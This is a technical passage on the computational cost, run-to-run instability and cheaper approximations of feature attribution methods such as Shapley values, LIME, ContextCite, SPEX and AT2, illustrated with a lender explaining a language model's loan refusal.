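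On small networks trained on tabular data, plain enumeration was faster up to $2^{20}$ versions but ran out of memory beyond that. The new algorithm found exact scores for up to $2^{25}$ versions in about five minutes. On one dataset with $2^{60}$ versions, it took 13 seconds to find each score to within 10% of the network's output. In an image test with $2^{64}$ versions, it found exact scores in 34 seconds because the output was the same across large groups of them. But it failed to produce tight bounds on three datasets with fewer than 60 variables. So the number of units alone does not determine how much computation is needed, which is difficult to predict for a given network. The algorithm also needs the network's weights, which the developers of closed language models do not release.

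### What language models add

*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists fast exact methods for trees, linear models, graph neural networks, nearest-neighbour models and a few others, but not for large language models. All of these methods exploit some structure. *TokenShapley* (2025) computes exact token scores in polynomial time, but for a nearest-neighbour model that stands in for the language model, so the scores describe the language model only as well as the stand-in approximates it.

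The remaining factor is queries, which take an unusual amount of compute with language models, partly because the inputs are long. A credit file with bank statements could easily run to 10,000 tokens. Even leave-one-out would then need 10,001 queries, and the model would process almost the whole file for each one, or about 100 million tokens in total. A 300-token letter would take about 90,000, so a file 33 times as long takes about 1,100 times as much processing.

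Researchers therefore score units larger than tokens and test only a very small sample of the possible versions of a context. In *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) score sentences and allow 20 to 60 queries per explanation in their main tests. In one test, a context had up to 40 segments, and so as many as a trillion possible versions, but each explanation was limited to 40 queries.

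Attribution for text output can require more computation if the model has to write new answers. Pan and colleagues avoid this by using the probability of the original answer. Without access to probabilities, the analyst has to generate a new answer for every version of the input. Naudot and colleagues, who generated new answers, add that every query is more expensive with models that reason at length before answering.

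Suppose a lender gives a model 4,000 tokens of lending policy followed by a 300-token letter of 20 sentences, and the model replies with a probability of default in 10 tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for one of the strongest public models in late 2026, lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Each sentence appears in half of all versions of the letter, so the average query has 4,150 input tokens. Exact scores for this one applicant would cost about $35,000, while sampling 100 orders would cost $64 and leave-one-out would cost 73 cents. If the model wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, the exact scores would cost another $42,000.

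### What batching and caching can save

Batching means processing many queries together. If the provider can run 1,000 at a time without slowing down, the time for 20 sentences falls from six days to about nine minutes, though the model still has to process every version. Anthropic also charges half price for queries submitted in bulk for later processing.

Prompt caching reduces the computation each query needs. A language model builds an internal record of the text as it processes it from left to right, and it can reuse the record of any opening passage that several queries share. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) uses this to compute Shapley values for clarifications added to a question. The question always comes first, so the model only has to process the clarifications that follow. The lender should likewise put the policy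 before the letter, because if the letter came first, deleting one of its sentences would change the record of everything after it, including the policy.

Versions of the letter also share openings with each other. For example, the version with sentences 1, 4 and 7 begins with the version that has only 1 and 4. With perfect reuse, the model would process just one new sentence per query, instead of an average of ten. This would cut processing of the letter tenfold, but exact attribution would still require 1,048,576 queries.

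Reusing the records of text *after* a deleted sentence would save more computation, but those records are no longer correct. *KVFocus* (2026) derives bounds on the error that such reuse introduces into the model's internal calculations. An attribution based on the reused records would still be approximate, and the purpose of querying every version is to get an exact one.

In the lender's case, caching saves more than batching. Reading the policy from the cache costs $0.20 per million tokens instead of $8, which cuts the bill from about $35,000 to $2,500. Anthropic lets customers combine caching with the batch discount, which lowers the bill to about $1,260, about 1/28 of the full price. Even with both discounts, exact scores for a 25-sentence letter would cost about $45,000, more than the 20-sentence letter cost at full price.

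## Why do affordable estimates change from run to run?

A lender that cannot justify spending over $1,000 to explain one refusal has to estimate the scores from a sample of the possible versions of the application. Each run draws a different sample and produces different scores. Two explanations of the same application can also differ for other reasons, and more computation removes only some of the differences.

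| What differs between the runs | Do more queries help? |
|---|---|
| The versions of the input that the method sampled | Yes, but halving the error takes four times as many |
| The reference values it drew | Yes, until it uses the whole reference dataset |
| The model's answer to the same input | Yes, if the analyst averages several answers |
| A setting, such as how LIME weights versions by closeness | No |
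| The model itself, after retraining | No |

### The cost of getting a ranking right

Suppose two factors in a refusal have Shapley values of 0.30 and 0.28, and the analyst estimates them by adding the units in random orders. A factor's contribution in any one order depends on which units were added before it, so it can be far from the average. Assume that the standard deviation of these contributions, their typical distance from the average, is 0.5 for both factors. This is realistic, because a factor that changes the output by 1 in 30% of orders and by 0 in the rest has an average of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.46.

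Averaging over *m* independent orders divides the standard deviation by √*m*, so after 100 orders each estimate is typically off by 0.05. The ranking depends on the difference between the two estimates. If their errors are independent, that difference has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.05, or about 0.071, while the true gap is only 0.02. The wrong factor therefore ranks higher about 39% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected from a random ranking.

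For a gap Δ and a standard deviation σ, the ranking reaches the desired reliability when Δ equals *z* standard deviations of the difference, where *z* is 1.645 for a 5% error rate:

$$\Delta = z\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}}\qquad\text{so}\qquad m=\frac{2z^2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

In the example, this gives about 3,400 orders. With 300 tokens, each order takes 299 new queries, for a total of about a million queries, or six days at half a second each. Because the formula squares the gap, halving the gap quadruples the number of orders. A gap of 0.01 would take about 13,500 orders and four million queries.

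Methods that use each query to update every unit's score are more efficient, but their query count still scales with the inverse square of the permitted error. *Adalina* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) proves that the number of queries sufficient for such a method grows in proportion to the number of units and to 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error across all the scores.

Assuming that errors are independent can underestimate the number of orders needed. When two units split the same credit, as two mentions of one missed payment do, one gains whatever the other loses, and the estimate can need up to twice as many orders.

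### Why small units are harder to rank

Suppose the two factors are sentences, and the analyst splits each into ten equally important words. The scores still add up to the same total, so each word scores about 0.030 in the first sentence and 0.028 in the second, and the gap shrinks from 0.02 to 0.002. If the noise also shrank to a tenth, the number of orders needed would stay the same.

Splitting a text into smaller units often reduces the noise in their scores by less than it reduces the scores themselves. Suppose that in 30% of orders, adding a ten-word sentence changes the output by 1, and that each of its words triggers this change in 3% of orders. A word's average effect is then a tenth of the sentence's, but the standard deviation falls only from 0.46 to 0.17. Ranking the words therefore takes about 14 times as many orders as ranking the sentences. Each order also has ten times as many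 units to add, so the total computation rises about 140-fold.

All of this noise comes from interactions between units. In a model without interactions, such as a linear one, a single ordering of the units gives exact scores for units of any size. Words in a sentence depend heavily on one another, so splitting sentences into words tends to increase the noise as well as the number of units.

Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) varied the size of the units directly in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*. They used LIME to explain how a neural network sorted scanned invoices, budgets and forms. Each block of text was one unit, and a grid divided the rest of the page into further units. They measured how well the rankings from repeated runs agreed, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

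| Grid over the rest of the page | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|
| One piece | 0.875 |
| 4 × 4 | 0.843 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.763 |
| 20 × 10 | 0.688 |
| 30 × 10 | 0.615 |

More samples improved agreement, but finer divisions needed far more of them. Part of the decline in agreement may be harmless, because the finer grids mostly cut up blank paper. If dozens of blank patches all have scores near zero, their order is arbitrary.

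### Measuring stability

The simplest measure of stability is the standard deviation of each score over repeated runs. But people who receive explanations usually see a short list of reasons, not the scores, so many studies compare rankings instead.

Top-*k* overlap, also known as Jaccard similarity, compares the sets *A* and *B* of the *k* highest-scoring units in two runs:

$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

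For the top three, it is 1 if the sets are the same, 0.5 if they share two units, 0.2 if they share one and 0 if they share none. Spearman's rank correlation compares the full rankings of all *n* units:

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between unit *i*'s ranks in the two runs. The result is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Kendall's W measures agreement across any number of runs, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

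How stable the estimates look depends on the measure. Suppose two runs rank 20 sentences identically, except that the first and second swap places. The rank correlation is 0.998 and the top-three overlap is 1, even though the main reason for the refusal has changed. If the third and fourth swap places instead, the correlation is the same but the overlap drops to 0.5.

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a similar conflict on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers. They explained the same predictions several times and compared the results in pairs. The distance between two lists of scores almost never exceeded their benchmark for random variation, but the top three variables differed in 10% to 65% of pairs, depending on the model and the sampling method. Tiny changes can reorder scores that are close together.

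### Repeated runs on real data

Researchers noticed early that LIME's explanations change from run to run. *S-LIME* (2021) used LIME to explain a single prediction from a breast cancer dataset 100 times, listing the top five features each time. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order changed. *BayLIME* (2020) points out that LIME spends most of its running time querying the model. Making fewer queries is therefore the obvious way to speed it up, but this makes its explanations less consistent.

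In *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) tested how many of the top Shapley value ranks they could confirm statistically after an ordinary run. They explained neural networks' predictions for 30 inputs from each of five datasets, 50 times each. On German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, for more than a quarter of the 30 applicants they could not confirm even the top-ranked variable at the 5% error level. At the 20% level, the median number of confirmed ranks was two.

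In Hwang and colleagues' study, the choice of reference alone was enough to change the top variable. Give Me Some Credit has only ten variables, so the study could use all 1,024 combinations of them. The variation between runs therefore came from which 100 borrowers the software drew as the reference. With a neural network, the top variable differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. For 67.7% of the 9,000 borrowers tested, the top variable was not the same in all five runs.

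Using 1,600 reference borrowers instead of 100 reduced the share of pairs with different top threes from 49% to 19%, but required 16 times as many model evaluations. On a small diabetes dataset, the variation almost disappeared when the researchers used all 313 training records as the reference. On German Credit, some variation remained even with the full reference, because the software sampled only 1,024 of the 65,536 combinations of its 16 variables.

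These rates vary greatly between datasets. With the same type of neural network, the top variable differed in only 4.4% of pairs on German Credit and 5.9% on the diabetes data. On Give Me Some Credit, several models' explanations varied more for confident predictions than for borderline ones.

### When the model's own answer varies

A language model usually samples each token of its answer from a probability distribution, so the same input can produce different answers. Naudot and colleagues worked out which properties of the Shapley value still hold when answers vary in this way.

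Additivity fails if the analyst queries the model again each time a calculation needs an output. In the earlier example with heavy debt and a missed payment, the denial score for debt alone is 2. This output raises the score for debt and lowers the score for the missed payment by the same amount, so it cancels out of the total. But suppose the model returns 2.4 when the analyst calculates the score for debt, and 2 when the analyst calculates the score for the missed payment. Debt then scores 3.2, the missed payment still scores 2, and the total is 5.2 instead of 5.

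Naudot and colleagues prove that two other properties still hold. Interchangeable units get equal scores, and a unit that never changes the output gets zero. But these guarantees apply only if the *observed* outputs match exactly. A comma with no effect on average will still get a small score whenever the answers with and without it happen to differ. Naudot and colleagues explicitly do not claim that exact matches are likely.

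Storing and reusing the model's answer to each version of the input restores all three properties. But each stored answer is still one random draw. If the analyst deletes the stored answers and starts again, the new scores will also add up but may be quite different from the old ones. Naudot and colleagues warn that storage can make the model look less random than it is in use. Averaging several answers for each version reduces the noise, but it restores additivity only if the analyst also stores and reuses the averages.

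In one test, GPT-4.1 mini diagnosed patients from four to ten symptoms, at a setting with little randomness. Each method was compared with Shapley values computed from fresh answers. Across different numbers of symptoms, Shapley values computed from stored answers matched that standard most consistently, while leave-one-out estimates fluctuated. Because the standard was itself noisy, the test cannot show which method was most accurate. Scoring the probability of the original answer avoids most of this noise, where the developer makes that probability available.

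### Settings and retraining

LIME's kernel width setting controls how quickly a version's weight falls as it differs more from the original. Changing it can reverse the sign of a feature's score. Suppose an existing loan raises the denial score by 3 in an otherwise blank file, but lowers it by 1 in a file that also shows five years of punctual repayments. If the applicant has both, a very narrow kernel puts almost all the weight on versions close to the actual file, so the loan scores about −1. A very wide kernel gives both effects equal weight, so the loan scores +1. More queries would make each score more precise but would not remove the difference between them.

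*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) shows mathematically that such reversals can happen, and recommends wide kernels. *Regional Explanations* (2026) reports that a slight change in kernel width could greatly alter the scores for a random forest trained on German Credit. A narrow kernel also wastes queries and makes the scores noisier, because fewer of the sampled versions count. According to *Green LIME* (2025), many of the versions that LIME samples are so far from the original that they get almost no weight.

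Retraining, by contrast, changes the model that the analyst is explaining. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) trained 100 models to predict defaults among 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan. The models had the same settings but different random seeds, the numbers that start a random-number generator. They performed almost equally well, each with a 77.4% to 78.1% chance of ranking a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter.

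Lin and Wang ranked 79 variables by their total SHAP scores in each of 100 models. Overall, the rankings agreed almost perfectly, with a Kendall's W of 0.9775, and the credit limit came first in 96 models. But the middle of the ranking was much less stable. One variable, which recorded whether a customer was using revolving credit in August, took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st.

The high W partly reflects variables that hardly matter. For example, an eight-month payment delay in April applied to only two of the 30,000 accounts, and it ranked last in every model. The researchers also split each month's repayment status into several yes-or-no variables, including the one that moved between 15th and 61st. Scoring each month's variables as a group might have given steadier ranks, but they did not test this.

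A more important limitation is that they added up the scores over many customers, which hides variation in the individual explanations. The study therefore cannot show how often retraining would change the main reasons given to one applicant. Hwang and colleagues compared individual explanations and found that retraining usually changed them more than resampling the reference did on small datasets, and less on large ones.

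An explanation can change after retraining and still be accurate, because two models can reach the same decision for different reasons. But Lin and Wang recommend that lenders scrutinize variables with unstable ranks more closely before using them in explanations to customers.

### Fixing the seed

Fixing the random seed is an easy way to get the same explanation every time, because each run then draws the same sample. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) recommends either a fixed seed or a deterministic sampling method to make LIME consistent. A fixed seed is useful for audits because someone else can reproduce the result.

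Fixing the random seed does not make the result more accurate. With 100 orders, the lender in the first example still has a 39% chance of ranking the wrong factor first. If it does, every rerun gives the same wrong answer, so the lender sees no sign of the error. The lender could also try several seeds and keep the ranking it prefers.

Explanation methods that avoid randomness can still be inaccurate. *OptiLIME* (2020) describes a variant of LIME that replaces random samples with existing training records similar to the case being explained. Its explanations are stable, but they can approximate the model poorly where there are few such records.

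Hwang and colleagues tested a common shortcut that condenses the reference data into 100 typical borrowers. It gave nearly the same explanation in every run. But for a decision tree trained on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top three variables differed from those computed with the full reference in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for ordinary random samples. The researchers note that the condensed data define a different reference, so the shortcut consistently explains decisions relative to that reference instead of the full one. Methods that are each stable can also disagree with one another for reasons unrelated to sampling.

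### Getting more from each query

Paired sampling reduces the noise itself. Each time the method samples a version of the input, it also queries the model on its complement. For example, if it samples a version of a letter with only sentences 1, 4 and 7, it also uses the version with only the other sentences. When the method samples orders instead, it follows each order with its reverse. In the two-factor example, an order and its reverse are the only two orders, so the pair gives the exact Shapley values.

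This works for any number of units if they interact only in pairs, since each pair's interaction goes to one unit in an order and to the other in its reverse. An interaction among three units goes to whichever comes last, so an order and its reverse split it between two of them. All three should get a third each, so some noise remains.

*shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for computing Shapley values, credits pairing with a significant reduction in variance. *Shapley Values: Paired-Sampling Approximations* proves that pairing benefits Kernel SHAP. In Li and colleagues' analysis of a different family of estimators, pairing always helps if the output for a version times the output for its complement is positive on average, but it increases the error if that average is negative enough. Pairing is therefore safe when the outputs are probabilities, which are never negative, but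 may not be when they are log-odds, which can be negative.

Estimates also improve when no version is sampled twice. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement* (2026) applies this to Kernel SHAP and uses methods from survey statistics to estimate the remaining error, which reaches zero once the sample includes every version. Sampling every version is realistic with ten variables, but no practical sample comes close to covering all versions of a 300-token text.

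### Confidence intervals, stopping rules and ties

An analyst can also report how noisy the estimates are. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) introduced confidence intervals for Kernel SHAP and a way to detect when the estimates have settled. In the example with true values of 0.30 and 0.28, typical 95% intervals after 100 orders would be 0.20 to 0.40 and 0.18 to 0.38. These overlap almost completely, so the lender cannot yet tell which factor matters more. The intervals cover only sampling error, so a poor choice of reference would not make them wider.

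Sampling until the top factor is significantly ahead and then stopping makes false findings more likely, because each check is another chance to mistake noise for a real difference. If two factors are exactly equal, five evenly spaced checks at the 5% level raise the chance of declaring a difference to about 14%.

Goldwasser and Hooker offer two ways around this. The first is to require stronger evidence at every check. The second is to discard the data for any two units the test fails to separate, then use the estimated gap between them to calculate how large a new sample to draw. In the example, their formula gives about 4,800 orders instead of 3,400, because confirming a ranking takes more evidence than getting it right. Even with 4,800, the test would confirm the ranking only about half the time.

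In the experiments, the error rates stayed within the chosen limits whenever the methods returned a result. But the method that required stronger evidence failed to confirm the order of the top five features in nine of ten settings. If two units have equal scores, no amount of sampling can correctly rank one above the other.

The remaining option is to report a tie. Hwang and colleagues propose running the explanation several times and showing how each variable's score and rank varied. In their example, the model rated a German Credit applicant a bad risk with 94% probability, but two of the five explanation runs had no top-three variables in common.

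| Variable | Median score | Range of scores | Range of ranks | Runs in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1–4 | 3 of 5 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1–5 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1–6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3–11 | 3 of 5 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2–5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2–11 | 1 of 5 |

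The researchers call a variable stable if it reaches the top three in at least four of the five runs. This applicant had no stable variables, which was unusually bad, since the median applicant in the dataset had three. The four-out-of-five rule is only an illustration, and the researchers have not validated it as a safety threshold.

A lender that has done five runs can average them, which cuts the sampling error by more than half. For this applicant, that might still not produce a clear top three, because the median scores of the first four variables span only 0.017, while the score for credit amount varied by 0.070 between runs. In that case, an accurate explanation would be that several factors mattered about equally, whether or not that fits the form in which the lender has to give its reasons.

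## Which methods get fine detail at lower cost, and what do they give up?

Most words in a long application have almost no effect on the decision, so a method that tests every word wastes most of its queries. Other methods use fewer queries by searching only the most promising part of the text, assuming few words matter, learning from the model's past behaviour, or reading signals from inside the model. Each of these relies on an assumption, and its scores can be badly wrong when that assumption fails.

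### Searching from coarse to fine

Suppose an application has 10 paragraphs, each with 10 sentences of 20 words, or 2,000 words in total. Leave-one-out on every word takes 2,001 queries. A search that starts with paragraphs takes only 41:

1. Query the model on the full text (1 query).
2. Remove each paragraph in turn, and pick the one that changes the output most (10 queries).
3. Remove each sentence of that paragraph in turn, and pick the top one (10 queries).
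4. Remove each word of that sentence in turn (20 queries).

Opening the top two paragraphs and then the top two of their sentences takes 71.

The search never returns to a part it has discarded. In the earlier letter, it would examine the sentence about the new job more closely but never test the missed payments, because the inheritance cancels out their effect.

A paragraph can also rank first because many small effects add up. A paragraph with ten sentences that add 0.5 points each outranks one with a single sentence that adds 3 points, so the search ends inside a 0.5-point sentence. And if two paragraphs mention the same missed payment, the search may skip both, because leave-one-out undercounts repeated facts.

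Monteiro Paes and colleagues built MExGen, a search of this kind for language models. It scores the large units, splits the top ones, leaves the rest whole, and scores the mixture again. For summaries, they split at most three sentences, each with a positive or negative score strong enough to pass a threshold. For question answering, they split only the top sentence. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) did the same with three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

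MExGen can use leave-one-out in each round, or either of two methods that capture some interactions. L-SHAP removes a unit together with up to two of its near neighbours, so it can detect an interaction between adjacent phrases but not between the first paragraph and the last. C-LIME fits a weighted sum, as LIME does, but uses about 10 queries per unit instead of thousands and removes at most three units at a time. In the 2,000-word example, C-LIME would need about 670 queries over three rounds, compared with 20,000 if it scored every word from the start.

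The method can work with a model that returns only text. To test it, Monteiro Paes and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring text first, up to 20% of the tokens, and measured how much the output changed. They compared the method with PartitionSHAP, which got at least as many queries. C-LIME's scores were between 3% and 39% better on all five combinations of model and dataset, though the largest model had only 20 billion parameters. In the 2025 conference version, they also report that MExGen's explanations were more faithful than those language models gave of their own answers.

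Whether people want the extra detail is less clear. In the paper's user study of 88 machine learning practitioners, 56% preferred explanations that mixed sentences with smaller units and 44% preferred sentences alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

*Believe The HiPe* (Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison, 2021) applies a similar search to images, called hierarchical perturbation. The method blurs large overlapping regions one at a time and records how much the model's confidence falls. It then splits every region that scores at least halfway between the lowest and highest scores so far, and repeats the process on the smaller regions. The overlap helps with features that lie on a border between regions, and in text it would help with phrases that straddle two chunks.

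Hierarchical perturbation took about 0.9 seconds per image, while two earlier methods that also needed only the model's outputs took 26 and 53 seconds. On one benchmark, its highest-scoring point fell on the right object 54.6% of the time, compared with 55.6% and 55.7% for the earlier methods. It has no random steps, so a second run gives the same result. But it changes only one region at a time, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that it misses cases where two separate features have a larger effect together than the sum of their individual effects. It also leaves out anything whose removal makes the model more confident, such as a mitigating fact in a refused application.

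The savings depend on how concentrated the important text is. If every part of the 2,000-word application passed the threshold, a search without overlaps would need 2,111 queries, more than leave-one-out would.

### Assuming that few units matter

A search has to guess early where to look. ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, introduced, instead tests the whole text at once. It generates random versions of the text, keeping each sentence with probability 1/2, and records how likely the model is to give its original answer to each version. It then converts these probabilities to log-odds $y_j$ and looks for the weights *w* and the constant *b* that minimise

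$$\sum_j\Bigl(y_j-b-\sum_i w_i z_{ij}\Bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_i|w_i|$$

where $z_{ij}$ is 1 if version *j* includes sentence *i* and 0 if not. The second term penalises every weight that isn't zero, so the regression gives most sentences a score of exactly 0 and needs less data to estimate the rest. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 queries were enough for an accurate fit. Leave-one-out would have taken 99.

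If the answer depends on *k* of *d* units, the number of queries grows roughly in proportion to *k* log *d*. Splitting 100 sentences into 2,000 words increases log *d* by only 65%, but *k* may rise much more. For example, if *k* rises from 3 sentences to 30 words, the method needs about 16 times as many queries.

With 32 queries, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention, gradients and text similarity on three benchmarks with two language models. In tests where a planted instruction had hijacked the model's answer, it ranked that instruction as the most influential sentence over 95% of the time. The same 32 queries can explain any number of statements in an answer. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored words instead of sentences, the method still did at least as well as the alternatives, but it predicted the effects of deletions less accurately than it did for sentences. They suggest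 this may be because an answer can depend on many words, and words depend on one another more than sentences do.

The weighted sum can understate repeated information. Suppose five sentences in a letter mention the same missed payment, and any one of them is enough to add 4 to the log-odds of denial. A given mention makes a difference only when the other four are absent, which happens in 1 of every 16 versions. With unlimited queries and no penalty, the regression would give each mention a score of 4/16 = 0.25, while the Shapley value would be 4/5 = 0.8. The penalty pushes the 0.25 closer to zero, so the most heavily documented fact in the letter could disappear from the explanation.

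Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend a check that would often catch this. The analyst sets aside a few queries, uses the scores to predict their outputs, and distrusts the explanation if the predictions are poor. But the check can't detect every problem with deletion. Suppose a letter reads, "My landlord is Mr Lee. My brother co-signed the loan. He has missed three payments." Deleting the middle sentence makes the landlord the one who missed the payments. The regression may predict the effect of that deletion correctly even though the deletion changed the meaning of the last sentence.

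ContextCite chooses all its queries in advance. Pan and colleagues choose each query in light of the previous answers, using a method that statisticians developed for the "multi-armed bandit", a gambler who must decide which slot machine to try next. The method keeps an estimate of each sentence's effect and of how uncertain that estimate is. In each round, it does the following:

1. Draw a plausible effect for every sentence at random, with more variation for uncertain ones.
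2. Keep the sentences whose drawn effects are positive, and delete the others.
3. Query the model on this version, and measure the probability of the original answer.
4. Update the estimates.

The bandit method concentrates its queries on sentences that seem to support the answer. With 40 queries per question, its top sentence was one that human annotators had marked as necessary evidence in 78% of 200 questions, compared with 68% for SHAP. Its advantage was largest with fewer queries. On one question-answering benchmark, the researchers removed the top sentence and measured how similar the new answer was to the old one. Lower similarity indicates a better explanation. With 20 queries, the similarity was 0.525 for the bandit method and 0.668 for SHAP, but with 60 it was 0.511 and 0.527.

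The method assumes that the effects of individual sentences add together, and it may settle on the wrong sentences too early. If an important sentence looks unhelpful in the first few queries, later rounds will mostly leave it out, and the method may never correct the mistake. Pan and colleagues say that SHAP and ContextCite may give more plausible results when many queries are available.

### Finding combinations

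The methods described so far give each unit one score, which can mislead when meaning depends on a combination of words. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Ordinary attributions give "never" and "fails" separate positive scores, although the positive meaning comes from their combination. A lender would have the same problem with "never missed a payment".

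SPEX looks for the combinations directly. It rewrites the model's outputs as a sum with one term for every possible set of units *T*:

$$v(S)=\sum_{T}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T)$$

Here |*S* ∩ *T*| is the number of units in *T* that are present. In the earlier example with heavy debt and a missed payment, the outputs are 0 with neither factor, 2 with debt alone, 1 with the missed payment alone and 5 with both. The four terms are 2 for the empty set, −1.5 for debt, −1 for the missed payment and 0.5 for the pair. The last term would be 0 if the factors did not interact.

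With *n* units, there are $2^n$ terms, but SPEX assumes that only a few are large and that each of those involves few units, usually fewer than five. It chooses its queries so that each large term is likely to stand out from the others in some group of queries. It then identifies the units in each large term using an error-correcting code, like those phones use to recover messages from noisy signals.

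SPEX needs about $C\,2^b\,t\log n$ queries, and Kang and colleagues set *C* = 3, *b* = 8 and *t* = 5. If the logarithm is to base 2, as is usual for such codes, a text of 1,000 words needs about 38,000 queries, which take more than five hours at half a second each. That is very few for a search through more than 166 million possible trios of words, but far more than most lenders could run for one refusal. On long texts, SPEX predicted the model's outputs for randomly masked inputs up to 20% more accurately than methods that give each unit a single score.

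*ProxySPEX* (2025) cuts the number of queries to about a tenth. It fits an ensemble of decision trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs and extracts the interactions from the trees. It assumes that when a combination matters, some of its smaller parts usually matter too. This assumption can fail. Suppose a model rejects an application that has a guarantor's name without a signature, or a signature without a name, but accepts one with both or neither. Averaged over these four cases, neither item has any effect alone, so neither one leads the search to the pair.

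### Faster Shapley values for text

*TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) aims to reduce both the number of queries and the time each one takes. It estimates Shapley values for whole documents, then for sentences in the high-scoring documents, and finally for words in the high-scoring sentences.

At each stage, TextGenSHAP runs the model on many altered versions of the input, which often produce the same few answers. It stores these answers and checks in one step whether the model would give one of them again, so the model generates an answer token by token only if the check fails. This doesn't change the results. Together with other savings, it cut the time for token-level explanations from hours to minutes, but it requires control over how the model generates text, which developers of closed models rarely offer. The method also discards low-scoring documents and sentences,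 so it can miss items whose effects cancel out, and its scores still contain sampling error.

*TokenShapley* avoids sampling by explaining a nearest-neighbour stand-in instead of the language model itself. For every token in the input, it stores a numerical representation of the text before that token. To explain a token in the answer, it finds the stored passages most similar to the text before the answer token. A vote among the tokens that followed those passages predicts the answer token, and each one's Shapley value measures its effect on the vote. On two benchmarks, this method located the sources of answer tokens 11% to 23% more accurately than earlier methods.

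The voting rule makes the method a poor fit for lending decisions. An input token can get a positive score only if it matches the token in the answer. This works well for a number or a name that the model copied from a document. But if the model answers "denied" and that word does not appear in the application, nothing in the application can get a positive score, however much it contributed to the refusal.

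### Explainers that learn in advance

A lender that explains thousands of decisions may do better to pay once for a program that learns to predict the scores. AT2, from Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learns from a language model's attention weights. A model has hundreds of separate "attention heads", each with its own weights. Some track the information that the answer uses, and others seem to track something unrelated. AT2 learns one coefficient $\theta_h$ for each head, and scores a unit by

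$$w_i=\sum_h \theta_h\,a_{h,i}$$

where $a_{h,i}$ is the attention that head *h* pays to unit *i* while the model writes the answer. To learn the coefficients, AT2 takes 2,000 example texts, hides random tokens in each one 32 times, and adjusts the coefficients until the scores predict how the probability of the answer changes.

Training AT2 takes about as much compute as 64,000 queries, but each explanation then takes less than half the time of a single query. After about 2,000 explanations, AT2 has used less compute in total than a method that makes 32 queries per explanation.

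In tests on three language models, AT2 was about as accurate as fitting a new regression for each text, which takes dozens of queries or more. Training it on general-purpose examples worked about as well as training it on the task at hand, and coefficients learned from tokens also worked for sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used AT2 to trace a model's final answer back to the reasoning it had written beforehand.

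AT2 needs the attention weights, so outsiders cannot use it on a closed model. It also applies the same coefficients to every text, although a head that is informative for news articles may not be for loan applications. Like ContextCite, it predicts the effects of deletions with a simple sum, so it can mishandle repeated information.

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* describes an explainer for closed models, trained in two stages on prompts and the target model's answers. The first stage trains a surrogate to give a low score, or "energy", to a prompt paired with its own answer and a higher one to mismatched pairs. Some mismatched pairs combine part of a prompt with part of the answer to a different prompt, so the surrogate can't rely only on the target model's general writing style.

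The second stage trains a small network, the interpreter, to select the prompt sentences that best account for a chosen sentence of the answer. It minimises

$$E(x_{\text{kept}},y)-E(x_{\text{dropped}},y)+\lambda\sum_i m_i$$

where *E* is the energy, *y* is the chosen sentence, and $m_i$ is close to 1 if the interpreter keeps sentence *i* and close to 0 if not. The selected sentences should therefore fit the answer well, the others should fit it badly, and the selection should be short. Once trained, the interpreter needs no queries to the target model. It returns a yes or no for each sentence instead of a graded score.

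The paper describes its attribution as observational rather than causal. The surrogate learns which sentences tend to occur with which answers, which can differ from what the model used. Suppose applicants who mention a missed payment usually also mention a recent divorce, and the model ignores the divorce. Both sentences would occur with refusals, and the interpreter might select either one. Deleting the divorce and querying the model would show that it has no effect, but the method's main advantage is avoiding such queries. During training, the interpreter can periodically query the target model on shortened prompts, which keeps the surrogate closer to the model's behaviour. The paper found this unnecessary on standard benchmarks but useful at larger scale.

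### Signals from inside the model

Anyone with the model's weights can use gradients to score every token without deleting any. A gradient measures how fast the output would change if the model's numerical representation of a token changed slightly. One backward pass, which works through the model's calculations in reverse, gives the gradients for all tokens at once.

But the effect of a very small change can differ greatly from the effect of removing the token. If the model is almost certain of its answer, small changes make little difference, so even the decisive tokens can have gradients close to zero. A common version of the method also sums the absolute values of the gradients, so a fact that hurt the applicant and a fact that helped can get the same score. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests, AT2 consistently outperformed gradients.

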